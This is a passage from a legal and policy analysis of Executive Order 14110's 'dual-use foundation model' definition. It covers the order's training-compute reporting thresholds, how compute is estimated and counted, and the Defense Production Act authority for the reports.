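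The order does not specify who must be able to modify the model easily. A company's engineers can change almost anything about a model they hold, while outsiders can do much more with an open-weight model than with one that stays on the company's servers. If the standard is ease for outsiders, a company could bring an unchanged model into the category by publishing its weights, whereas publication makes no difference if the standard is ease for the developer. The developer's ability seems the more sensible standard, because section 4.2 required reports on models that companies had not yet decided to release.

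Under the last sentence of the definition, a model still qualifies if its developer supplies it with technical safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities. If a chatbot refuses every question about nerve agents, testers therefore have to judge it by what it could answer without the refusals. Without this provision, a company could have kept its model out of the category by training it to refuse. It also fits the concern about theft in section 4.2, since someone who steals the weights can try to remove the refusals.

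Whether a model meets the definition is less clear when the developer removes the dangerous ability itself. The developer might leave virology papers out of the training data. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the agency's report on open-weight models, describes another method, tuning the model before release to weaken its grasp of dangerous information. If the knowledge is gone, the model no longer performs well at the dangerous tasks, and its status depends on how easily somebody could restore that ability. The agency conceded that researchers had only a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work, so even a well-informed official would have struggled to judge this with confidence.

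### The definition and the duty to report

Companies had to report plans as well as finished models, and a plan has no performance to measure, so the drafters applied section 4.2(a) to "potential" dual-use foundation models. They did not define "potential", and almost any large model might turn out to be dangerous, so companies could not have known from the word alone which models to report. Anderljung and colleagues had faced the same difficulty in July 2023, when they wrote in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* that binding rules would need a much more precise definition than theirs and that they were not yet confident in one.

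Section 4.2(b) set a precise interim threshold of 10^26 operations for "any model" and 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats the order as having two definitions, a broad one that depends on judgment and a temporary one that a company can check for itself. On this reading, compute was the only test for general models during the interim.

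That is probably the best reading, though the order's text in the Federal Register leaves room for doubt. Section 4.2(a) lists the information companies must provide and describes most of it as concerning "dual-use foundation models". A company that trained an enormous weather model could have argued that it had passed the threshold but had no dual-use foundation model to describe.

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in the Federal Register (2024) was inconsistent about whether a model had to meet the definition before a company had to report it. In the preamble, BIS wrote that it intended the requirements for dual-use foundation models that met its technical conditions, which implies that a model had to meet both the definition and the conditions. The operative part applied to any training run above 10^26 operations, which implies that the amount of computation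 was enough. BIS also copied the definition from section 3(k) of the order into the rule and split it into lettered elements, but a company could tell whether it had to notify the bureau without consulting them.

A model could meet the definition but fall below the reporting threshold. CNAS used GPT-4 as its example of the category, yet Gupta and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for its training, less than a quarter of the interim threshold of 10^26. An official could therefore have considered GPT-4 a dual-use foundation model even though the interim threshold did not require OpenAI to report it. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations by July 2024. For at least the first eight months after the order, the category may have included existing models while the threshold covered only models still in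 training or planning.

*Training Compute Thresholds* defends the arrangement on the grounds that a compute figure can identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, and testing can then show which are dangerous. It adds that a company should be able to relax its security measures if it shows that its model lacks dangerous abilities. The order's interim rule, by contrast, would have required a company to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if the model failed at every dangerous task.

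Lawmakers elsewhere tried to connect the two tests more closely. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", but regulators can also designate a model that has them and was trained with less compute. A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others that their developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. Both approaches can cover a dangerous model that was trained with too little compute to meet the order's interim threshold, but they also face the problem of measuring ability. Vinh Nguyen, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, considered the definition of a "covered frontier model" the hardest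 part of the 2026 order to carry out.

### Three models put to the test

The table applies section 3(k) and the interim threshold to three hypothetical models. The first is a small model, with perhaps 7 billion parameters, that can break into many kinds of software. The second is a general language model with 70 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. The third is trained on DNA and protein sequences and works only in biology.

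| Test | Small cyber model | Large open-weight model | Biological sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad data | Unclear if mostly code | Yes | Unclear |
| Self-supervision | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Tens of billions of parameters | No | Yes | Varies; often no |
| Wide range of contexts | Unclear | Yes | No |
| High performance at dangerous tasks | Yes | Depends on tests and on ease of modification | Possibly |
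| **Meets section 3(k)** | No | Unclear | No |
| **Interim duty to report** | Only above 10^26 operations | Only above 10^26 operations | Above 10^23 operations |

The small cyber model is outside the definition because of its size, even if it could disable hospitals or power stations. It would almost certainly be below the compute threshold too. Gupta and colleagues list an estimate of 2.5 × 10^23 operations for Gemma-7B, an open Google model of about the same size.

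Small models can beat larger ones at particular tasks. Gupta and colleagues compared published results on RefCOCO, which tests whether a model can pick out the part of an image that a phrase describes. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 out of 100, and PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. Armies can use this skill to find targets, so the example has some bearing on security. But UniLSeg is a specialist and PaliGemma is a generalist, so the comparison shows only that parameter counts are a poor guide to narrow skills. A small model that rivaled the largest ones across many subjects would be stronger evidence against the size condition.

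The definition also leaves a gap when a developer combines several small models. The order defines an AI model as one component of an information system, so the parameter threshold presumably applies to each model separately. A system of ten small models could therefore be more dangerous than a single large model without containing a dual-use foundation model.

Whether the large open-weight model meets the definition depends on the fifth condition. Its refusals do not exempt it, and anyone who downloads it can try to modify it. The order does not fix a date for the assessment. If researchers discover an easy way to bring out dangerous skills a year after release, the model could meet the definition then, when copies are already on thousands of computers. A developer required to report would also have had to state who possessed the weights, which nobody could do for a published file.

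In practice, the models of the time did not raise these questions for section 4.2. Gupta and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama-3-70B took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a sixteenth of the threshold. The questions did arise for NTIA, which had to study open-weight models whether or not anyone had to report them. NTIA admitted that "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" differ but used them as synonyms, which let it discuss open models as a group without first deciding which met the fifth condition.

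The definition and the threshold conflict most sharply for biological models. A biological model's training data may cover all life on Earth and still be narrow compared with the internet. The model is not applicable across a wide range of contexts in the ordinary sense, so it should fall outside section 3(k). It may also be more useful to specialists than to the non-experts in the order's first example. Yet section 4.2(b) gives such models a threshold a thousand times lower than the general one.

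The drafters seem to have wanted reports on biological models even though their own definition in section 3(k) did not fit them. If a model had to meet that definition before the lower threshold mattered, the threshold would apply to almost nothing, and courts usually avoid interpretations that leave part of a legal text without effect. *Training Compute Thresholds* mentions an estimate that put one model above the lower threshold by July 2024, so it was low enough to matter. The word "primarily" leaves unclear whether the threshold covers a model trained on a mixture of sequences and scientific papers. BIS left biological models out of its proposed rule and planned a separate survey for them.

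### Objections from open-weight developers and small firms

Complaints about the wording began within days. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden a letter. Press Herald reported that it was signed by Amjad Masad of the software company Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said compulsory reports would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. He and the AI researcher Andrew Ng also feared for open-source projects. *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024), a University of Minnesota law journal article, dates the letter to 3 November 2023 and says the signers offered to discuss rules under which open-source AI could develop.

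Stout made the most detailed case against the definition. He argued that nearly every tool, including encryption, is "dual use" in the order's sense, and that even a sophisticated statistical analysis program might qualify. He said small firms that could not afford to comply might hide their projects until they were well advanced. He also asked how a developer in a garage could commit to open source if the order covered TensorFlow and PyTorch, two free code libraries for building AI.

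Parts of Stout's argument go too far. Section 3(k) does not cover every tool that someone could misuse, and very few statistical programs have tens of billions of parameters. TensorFlow and PyTorch are not models. Stout is more convincing about uncertainty. A start-up adapting a large open-weight model could not easily have told from section 3(k) alone whether the result was in the category, and legal advice on the question would have cost money.

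The main reply was that the compute threshold protected these firms, even if the definition might seem to include them. Narayanan and colleagues wrote the day after the signing that every open model so far was well below 10^26 operations, and that the order contained no licensing or liability rules. On balance, they considered the order good news for openness. BIS later supported this view with its estimate in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or computing clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The proposed rule's definition of "company" could include universities and research centers, but few of those could afford a training run of that size.

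The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) treated section 3(k) as a protection, with a high threshold that most companies would never reach. It urged NTIA to keep the order's definition because a change might burden researchers and developers whose models fell below that threshold. Stout, a critic of regulation, read the same words in nearly the opposite way, as allowing officials to include almost anyone.

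The threshold protected small firms less reliably than the reply suggests, because Commerce could change it. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledged this and thought the reports might become a step toward licensing. They also expected some developers to keep their models just under the limit if reporting proved burdensome. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, criticized the threshold as too difficult to enforce, according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). If he was right, small firms had less protection than the government claimed, but large firms could also have avoided reporting more easily.

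The critics were right that the definition was loose but mostly wrong about whom it burdened in 2023 and 2024. The looseness had more effect outside section 4.2, on NIST's testing guidelines and NTIA's study of open-weight models, because neither agency had a compute threshold for deciding which models the definition covered.

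## Counting training compute against the threshold

Section 3(k) relied so much on judgment that companies had to use the numbers in section 4.2(b) to determine whether they had to report. The order set one threshold for general models, a much lower one for biological models, and a third for computing clusters, but gave almost no instructions for counting toward any of them.

### The thresholds in 2023 and 2024

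The first column of figures comes from the order's text in the Federal Register, and the second from the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed there eleven months later.

| Condition | Order's interim conditions, October 2023 | BIS's proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
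| Cluster's theoretical peak speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster's network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster's location | A single data center | No condition |

The network condition exists because training divides the work on one model among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Fast computers with slow links between them are of little use for this. BIS would have excluded some slower clusters by raising the figure to 300 gigabits per second. It would also have brought in clusters spread over several sites by dropping the single-site condition, although the rule still referred to "data center networking", which left some doubt about whether long-distance links counted. BIS gave no reasons for either change and asked for comments.

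The phrase "without sparsity" excludes a speedup that manufacturers include in their advertised figures. Some chips can run twice as fast by skipping part of the arithmetic when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a certain pattern. Training rarely benefits from this, so the advertised figure would make a cluster look twice as powerful for training as it is.

For cloud companies with foreign customers, the interim conditions in section 4.2(c) covered a customer's model only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster that met the speed, network and location requirements. A model trained slowly on a smaller cluster would not have been covered. The interim conditions also had no lower threshold for biological models.

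The threshold for models counts total operations, which are easy to confuse with operations per second. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press story, described the threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A machine that fast would be a million times as fast as the order's large-scale cluster and would reach the threshold for a reportable training run in one second.

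### Estimating a model's training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, using a formula that is common among AI researchers:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token is a word or a piece of one.

The six is the number of operations that training takes for each parameter and token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction by multiplying an incoming number by each parameter and adding the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. The computer then works backward through the network from the error in the prediction. For each parameter, it calculates how much that parameter contributed to the error and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition,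 so this backward pass adds four operations.

*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, builds the factor the same way, multiplying two operations per connection by three. The paper, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, describes the ratio between the forward and backward passes as relatively stable. The formula leaves out some work, such as comparing the tokens of a long text with one another, so its results are approximate.

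Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta published the same figure, which is a little over a third of the threshold. To pass 10^26 with a model of that size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. A developer training a model of one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would pass it comfortably:

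6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

The other method that Sevilla and colleagues describe estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilization, which is the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. At the chip's peak of about 989 trillion operations per second for the number format Meta used, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At the 30 percent utilization that Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming for language models, the total is 3.3 × 10^25, and at 40 percent it is 4.4 × 10^25. Meta's own figure falls between these two results, which are both well below the threshold.

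At least one well-known model passed the biological threshold while the order was in force. EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a model for designing proteins, in June 2024. The developers reported that its largest version, with 98 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, nearly eleven times the biological threshold but only about a hundredth of the general one. They also reported a data set of 771 billion unique tokens. With that number for D, the formula gives only 4.5 × 10^23, probably because D should include every token processed, and developers often pass the same data through a model more than once. A company that used the size of its data set for D could therefore underestimate its total by half or more.

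### From a cluster to a training run

At 40 percent utilization, a cluster at the reporting threshold, a peak of 10^20 operations per second, performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The order therefore required reports on clusters that could train a reportable model in roughly a month. Smaller clusters could still train such a model, but would take longer.

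The number of chips in such a cluster depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Most of the speeds below come from *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The 16-bit speed for the H100 comes from Nvidia.

| Chip and number format | Peak operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 |
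|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 trillion | About 25,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | About 51,000 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 trillion | About 101,000 |
| A100 (the previous generation), 16-bit | 312 trillion | About 321,000 |

BIS removed one factor of two from the calculation by excluding sparsity, but neither the order nor the proposed rule specified a numerical precision. An operation on an 8-bit number therefore counted the same as one on a 16-bit number. Both texts refer to speed "for training AI" or "for AI training", which suggests using whatever format developers train in, but developers were using both. In September 2024, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis. Its peak speed was 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, just under the threshold, and almost twice the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic.

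The 29-day estimate also depends on numerical precision. If the owner rates a cluster at 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic but trains in 16-bit, the same run takes about 58 days.

### Which operations count

Section 4.2(b) applied to a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. The order did not define which operations count as training, and BIS later resolved only part of that ambiguity.

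Section 3(m) of the order defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, so a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, should count as two operations. The order doesn't say this explicitly, but BIS did in a note, citing industry conventions. Epoch AI also counts two, to match the way chipmakers report speed. If a company could have counted the pair as one, the total for the trillion-parameter model above would have fallen to 6 × 10^25 operations, and the model would have gone unreported.

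The words "or assignment" cause a smaller problem, because a computer assigns a number whenever it stores one, and the standard estimates don't count that. A literal reading of the definition would produce a higher total than any developer would calculate. Developers also discard some intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, which can raise the number of operations per parameter per token from six to about eight. The order's wording seems to include these repeated operations, since they are part of the computing power used, but 6ND does not.

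Training compute is easier to count for mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their parameters into groups called "experts" and use only a few groups for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 operations with the full parameter count and 3.3 × 10^24 with the active parameters. The lower figure is correct because the order's threshold is measured in operations, and skipped parameters require none. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be large enough for section 3(k) and still fall well below the threshold.

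The order did not address fine-tuning, but BIS's proposed rule defined training to include "fine tuning like reinforcement learning from human feedback", a method that adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, recommends counting only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data. It argues that the evidence linking compute to performance comes from pre-training, and that companies that repeatedly adapt a model would otherwise have to measure it again each time. Heim and Koessler add that fine-tuning typically uses about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14 percent in the large cases they knew of.

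That last point has weakened since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of total training compute when the European Union was drafting its AI Act, but notes that developers now also use substantial compute in later stages, such as training models to reason. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. BIS's choice to include fine-tuning now looks better, at least when the same company does both pre-training and fine-tuning.

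BIS's proposed rule is less clear about how to add the stages together. It applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations and defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would be above the order's threshold. But if each stage counts as a separate run, neither would be above the threshold in BIS's rule.

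The same doubt arises when a second company continues the training. A firm could download Llama 3.1 405B and train it with another 7 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to about 1.1 × 10^26. The resulting model would be above the threshold under the order, but the firm's own run would be below it under the proposed rule. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this in *Frontier AI Regulation* and suggested minimal requirements for publishing models within one or two orders of magnitude of a threshold, but neither the order nor BIS adopted any.

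Synthetic data is text or other material that one model produces to train another. Neither US text settles whether to count the operations used to produce it. A recital in the EU's AI Act does count them, along with fine-tuning. The amounts may be small, since writing a token requires only a forward pass. A trillion-parameter model that wrote a trillion tokens would use 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2 percent of the general threshold. However, a developer may generate many times more text than it keeps. It is also unclear how to treat the compute used to train the first model, since some of that model's abilities pass to the second. BIS's definition seems to leave out both kinds of compute because it depends on a model learning from data.

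Developers also use much of their computing on runs they discard. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final run as the last step after experiments at various scales and models that the company never releases. The order's reference to "any model" suggests that a company should not add separate experiments together. Under the proposed rule, a failed run above 10^26 operations would have been reportable by itself, even if it produced no usable model.

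Neither text deals with failures during a run. When a machine breaks or training goes wrong, engineers may return to an earlier saved version and repeat the work. Clark suggests multiplying cost estimates by 1.5 to allow for bugs and similar problems. If the wasted operations count toward the threshold, a developer that planned to use 7 × 10^25 could exceed it by accident.

Developers can also merge models by combining the weights of two or more, sometimes with almost no further training. If two models each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the merged model took 1.2 × 10^26 in total, although no single run was that large. Epoch AI includes the compute used to train component models when it estimates a total, which seems sensible. The order's phrase "trained using" could also support adding the figures together, but the proposed rule's emphasis on runs suggests counting each run separately.

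The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, offered guidance on measuring training compute in its *Issue Brief*. Heim and Koessler recommended following it, but thought the exact method mattered little because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. They are right about models clearly below or above the 10^26 threshold, such as those at 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26 operations. For a model at 9 × 10^25, the method could decide whether the company had to report, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting would have chosen a method that kept its count below the threshold. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the EU's AI Act, also concludes that regulators need standard methods.

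### Where 10^26 came from

The earliest likely source of the 10^26 threshold is *Frontier AI Regulation*, from July 2023. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold and suggested that smaller models could receive a "blanket exemption", to reassure academics and small firms. They estimated that the compute for a training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more. They said they had no definite recommendation.

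The number next appeared in Congress on 19 September 2023, in testimony by Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at the RAND Corporation who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that a security requirement could apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before". Biden signed the order six weeks later.

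RAND's connection to the order makes it unlikely that the numbers in the testimony and the order match by coincidence. In a letter to RAND's president, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts and were especially involved in section 4. Cruz, a hostile critic of the order, exaggerated when he claimed that it captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessments before and during training, and he suggested that the government could hold back models that were not safe enough, a power that section 4.2 did not contain.

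The order's cluster threshold also differs from Alstott's suggestion of reports on clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 2 × 10^19 in 8-bit, so the order's threshold was five to ten times higher.

No public document records who chose 10^26, 10^23, 10^20 or 100 gigabits per second for the order, or what evidence they considered. The drafters may have intended the month-long run that connects the two main thresholds, but nobody involved has confirmed it. The simplest and probably best explanation for 10^26 is that the drafters took a number already in circulation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that various scholars and AI companies had supported thresholds of this kind, so the general idea was not unique to RAND.

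According to KSL, people who wrote such rules accepted that the number was an imperfect starting point, and Biden's order treated it as temporary. It has nonetheless lasted, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as having become a standard for additional scrutiny.

### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* makes the fullest case for using compute to decide which models deserve attention. More training compute generally lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data. Lower loss tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities can bring greater risks. Because each of these correlations is imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk and would not use it alone to decide which safety measures a company must take. They think a crude measure is acceptable when it triggers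 a requirement that places little burden on the company, such as a notification or a round of tests.

Other laws also set thresholds using something easy to measure. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to assess certain risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. The user count helps the regulator decide where to look first, but it doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

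Compute can be predicted before training begins, and it is harder to manipulate than the result of an ability test. A company can train a model to do worse on a particular test without making it much less useful, but cutting compute usually weakens the whole model. A cloud provider can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. An outside check like this would be hard to arrange when a company uses its own chips.

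The expense keeps most developers below the threshold. Clark calculates that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 35 million hours on H100s, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization. At $2 an hour, that comes to $69 million, or $104 million with the allowance for failures. Using 16-bit arithmetic would raise the $69 million to nearly $140 million. Heim and Koessler estimate about $70 million and describe their assumed rental price as optimistic. These figures exclude salaries and earlier experiments.

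BIS's estimate that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds supports the claim that few firms would bear the burden. The range covers models and clusters together, so it does not show how many firms, if any, had a model above the threshold. BIS also noted that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Heim and Koessler, who distinguish thresholds above, at and below the level of the largest current models, consider this intentional. The United States set its threshold above that level, which keeps costs low but may miss dangerous models that already exist. The EU set its threshold ten times lower, which included several models on the market.

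The argument from expense fails for biology, because the lower threshold did not guarantee that only rich companies would have to report. At Clark's prices, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford, and a cluster at the order's threshold could perform them in 42 minutes. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for biological models. They noted that specialized biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, that data quality matters more for them, and that researchers had less evidence on how their abilities grow with scale. The lower threshold might still have been worth having for the information it would provide about a worrying field.

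Reaching even the general threshold would have become less expensive over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $70 million run would cost about $19 million after four years, and many more companies could afford one. That is a reason to raise the threshold, but developers also find ways to get the same abilities from less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that would fall by formula as new models did better on standard tests, much as some dollar amounts in US law change with inflation. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to update the conditions regularly but did not specify a direction, and BIS kept the threshold at 10^26 in its 2024 proposal.

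## Finding the legal power to demand reports

Companies could use the order's thresholds to determine whether they had to report, but Commerce needed a statute to compel those reports. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which is best known for making factories fill military orders first. The relevant provision was the less familiar section 705, which lets the government collect information from industry.

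### The three titles still in force

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. By the middle of 1953, it had let four of the act's seven titles expire. Those four covered seizing property, fixing wages and prices, settling labor disputes, and controlling credit. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, counts at least 53 reauthorizations of the rest since 1950.

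Title I lets the President require a company to accept a contract and perform it ahead of its other work, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. Under BIS's regulations, an agency gives a priority contract one of two ratings, DO or DX. DX contracts take priority over DO contracts, and both take priority over unrated work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used priority orders to get masks and ventilators delivered on the government's schedule. But according to Bullock and colleagues, no President has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

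Title III authorizes spending on industries that the country's defense needs, through purchases, purchase commitments, subsidies, loans and loan guarantees. Biden used it in March 2023 to support domestic production of printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging. On 8 October 2026 the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries.

Title VII contains the act's definitions, its expiry date and several unrelated powers, including sections 705 and 708. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements with the President's approval and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use such an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, or even to pause training.

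### What section 705 allows

Section 705(a) of the Defense Production Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," for enforcing or administering the act. This power includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

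The section also limits this power. The President must issue regulations ensuring that, before starting an inquiry, officials define its scope and purpose and confirm that no government agency or other responsible body already has adequate data. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to enforce it.

Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would hardly deter a company planning a training run of 10^26 operations, which cost about $70 million by 2024 estimates. Prison is a more serious threat, but prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was willful.

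Section 705(d) also forbids officials to publish information that the President considers confidential, or that the company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the President decides that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer. In its 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, BIS promised to treat everything it received as confidential. This protected trade secrets and details of how companies guarded their models, but it also prevented outsiders from checking what the government had learned.

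Executive Order 14110 cited the DPA without naming a section. Bullock and colleagues identified it as section 705 because the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" closely follows that section's wording. They also cited a public discussion in January 2024 in which Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, described the demand as a survey under the act. BIS confirmed this by quoting section 705(a) in its proposed rule.

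The statute gives the power to the President, so BIS also had to show how it had received that power. Barack Obama had delegated it to the Secretary of Commerce in Executive Order 13603 of March 2012, and the department had then delegated it to BIS. A President can change these delegations without asking Congress. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reports that Donald Trump amended the 2012 order so that the Interior and Energy departments could use certain energy powers independently. A later President who wanted AI reports could similarly give the task to a different agency.

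BIS still routinely surveys defense suppliers under section 705, as it did in its 1994 study of the AI sector. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing organizations to find out what prevents defense suppliers from making more use of additive manufacturing, a group of methods that includes 3D printing. Executive Order 14110 applied the same power to far fewer companies to seek information about individual models, including some that did not yet exist.

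### From "national defense" to reports on AI models

"National defense" has a broad meaning in the act. It covers military and energy production, certain aid to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and activities directly related to any of these. Congress has expanded the definition several times, and it now also includes some emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The argument for section 4.2 starts from this definition and has five steps:

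1. The government may collect information that it needs to administer the DPA.
2. The act is meant to ensure that American industry can meet the needs of national defense, in this broad sense.
3. Defense contractors and operators of critical infrastructure use AI and will probably come to depend on large general models.
4. The government may therefore have to help secure a supply of models that work and are safe to rely on.
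5. To decide whether to act, it needs to know who is building such models, how they perform and how well their developers protect them.

Under Section 4.2(a), Commerce was to require the reports in order to ensure and verify the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. Laws about supply are ordinarily concerned with availability. The words "safe" and "reliable" extend that concern to the quality of what industry supplies, which is how test results for dangerous abilities could become relevant to the Defense Production Act.

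The first two steps follow closely from the statute. The third was a reasonable prediction in 2023. The fourth is the easiest to challenge, because a model can be reliable for a defense contractor and still help someone else make a weapon. If the government is concerned about misuse by outsiders, it must also argue that such misuse affects the national defense. It can probably do so because the definition of national defense includes "homeland security," but that argument has little to do with how much industry can produce.

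A smaller problem is that the word "including" in the order implies that the reports also served purposes other than national defense and critical infrastructure. Section 705 would not support a demand made only for those other purposes.

### BIS's case in 2024

BIS set out its legal reasoning in September 2024, almost a year after the order. It first described how companies already used AI in defense products. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers used it to improve maneuverability and accuracy, makers of satellites and radar used it to separate signals from noise, and cybersecurity firms used it to respond to attacks faster. BIS argued that dual-use foundation models could improve all these products, and that foreign governments and industries were working to adopt such models. It concluded that the ability of American defense firms to integrate them was "essential to the national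 defense."

BIS reasoned that the government therefore needed to know how many companies were building the models, or had the hardware to do so, in case it had to stimulate development. It also needed to know how developers tested their models, because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people. Finally, it needed to know how well developers protected their models, because an enemy might disable or manipulate one that the military relied on.

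BIS turned only at the end to the possibility that foreign adversaries or non-state groups would use the models to develop weapons. Even there it returned to industry, writing that test results would help the government decide whether the defense industrial base needed new investment. It added that the government might have to counteract dangerous abilities or ensure adequate safeguards against theft and misuse.

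Most of this reasoning resembles that of the Pentagon's 2019 strategy. BIS was proposing a rule about models that might help someone make a biological weapon, but in most of its legal case it treated them as useful components that the military might be unable to get. The DPA encouraged this approach because its findings concern production, supply and the competitiveness of American industry.

The reasoning fits some parts of the rule poorly. BIS's examples of AI already in defense products, such as software that flies an aircraft, were mostly specialized systems, which fall outside section 3(k). Its threshold was above nearly every model in use, so the reports would have covered few models that a defense contractor could have been using. BIS also wanted test results on dangers such as a model copying itself to another computer, which a radar manufacturer has little reason to care about.

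Still, a legal justification does not have to describe an agency's main motive. Courts usually ask whether an agency's stated reasons are genuine and support what it did. BIS's reasons were probably good enough to justify questions about ownership, security and reliability. The questions about weapons and self-replication depended more on its argument about adversaries, which was short.

### Objections to using the act

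Republican officials, libertarian commentators and technology lobbying groups opposed the use of the DPA. Utah and 19 other states submitted a comment to NIST in February 2024, and Bullock and colleagues cite it among the challenges to the order's legality. NIST had asked for views on its own tasks under other sections of the order. It had no control over Commerce's demands under the DPA, so the comment recorded the states' objection but gave no one who could act on it a reason to respond.

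#### The act is about production

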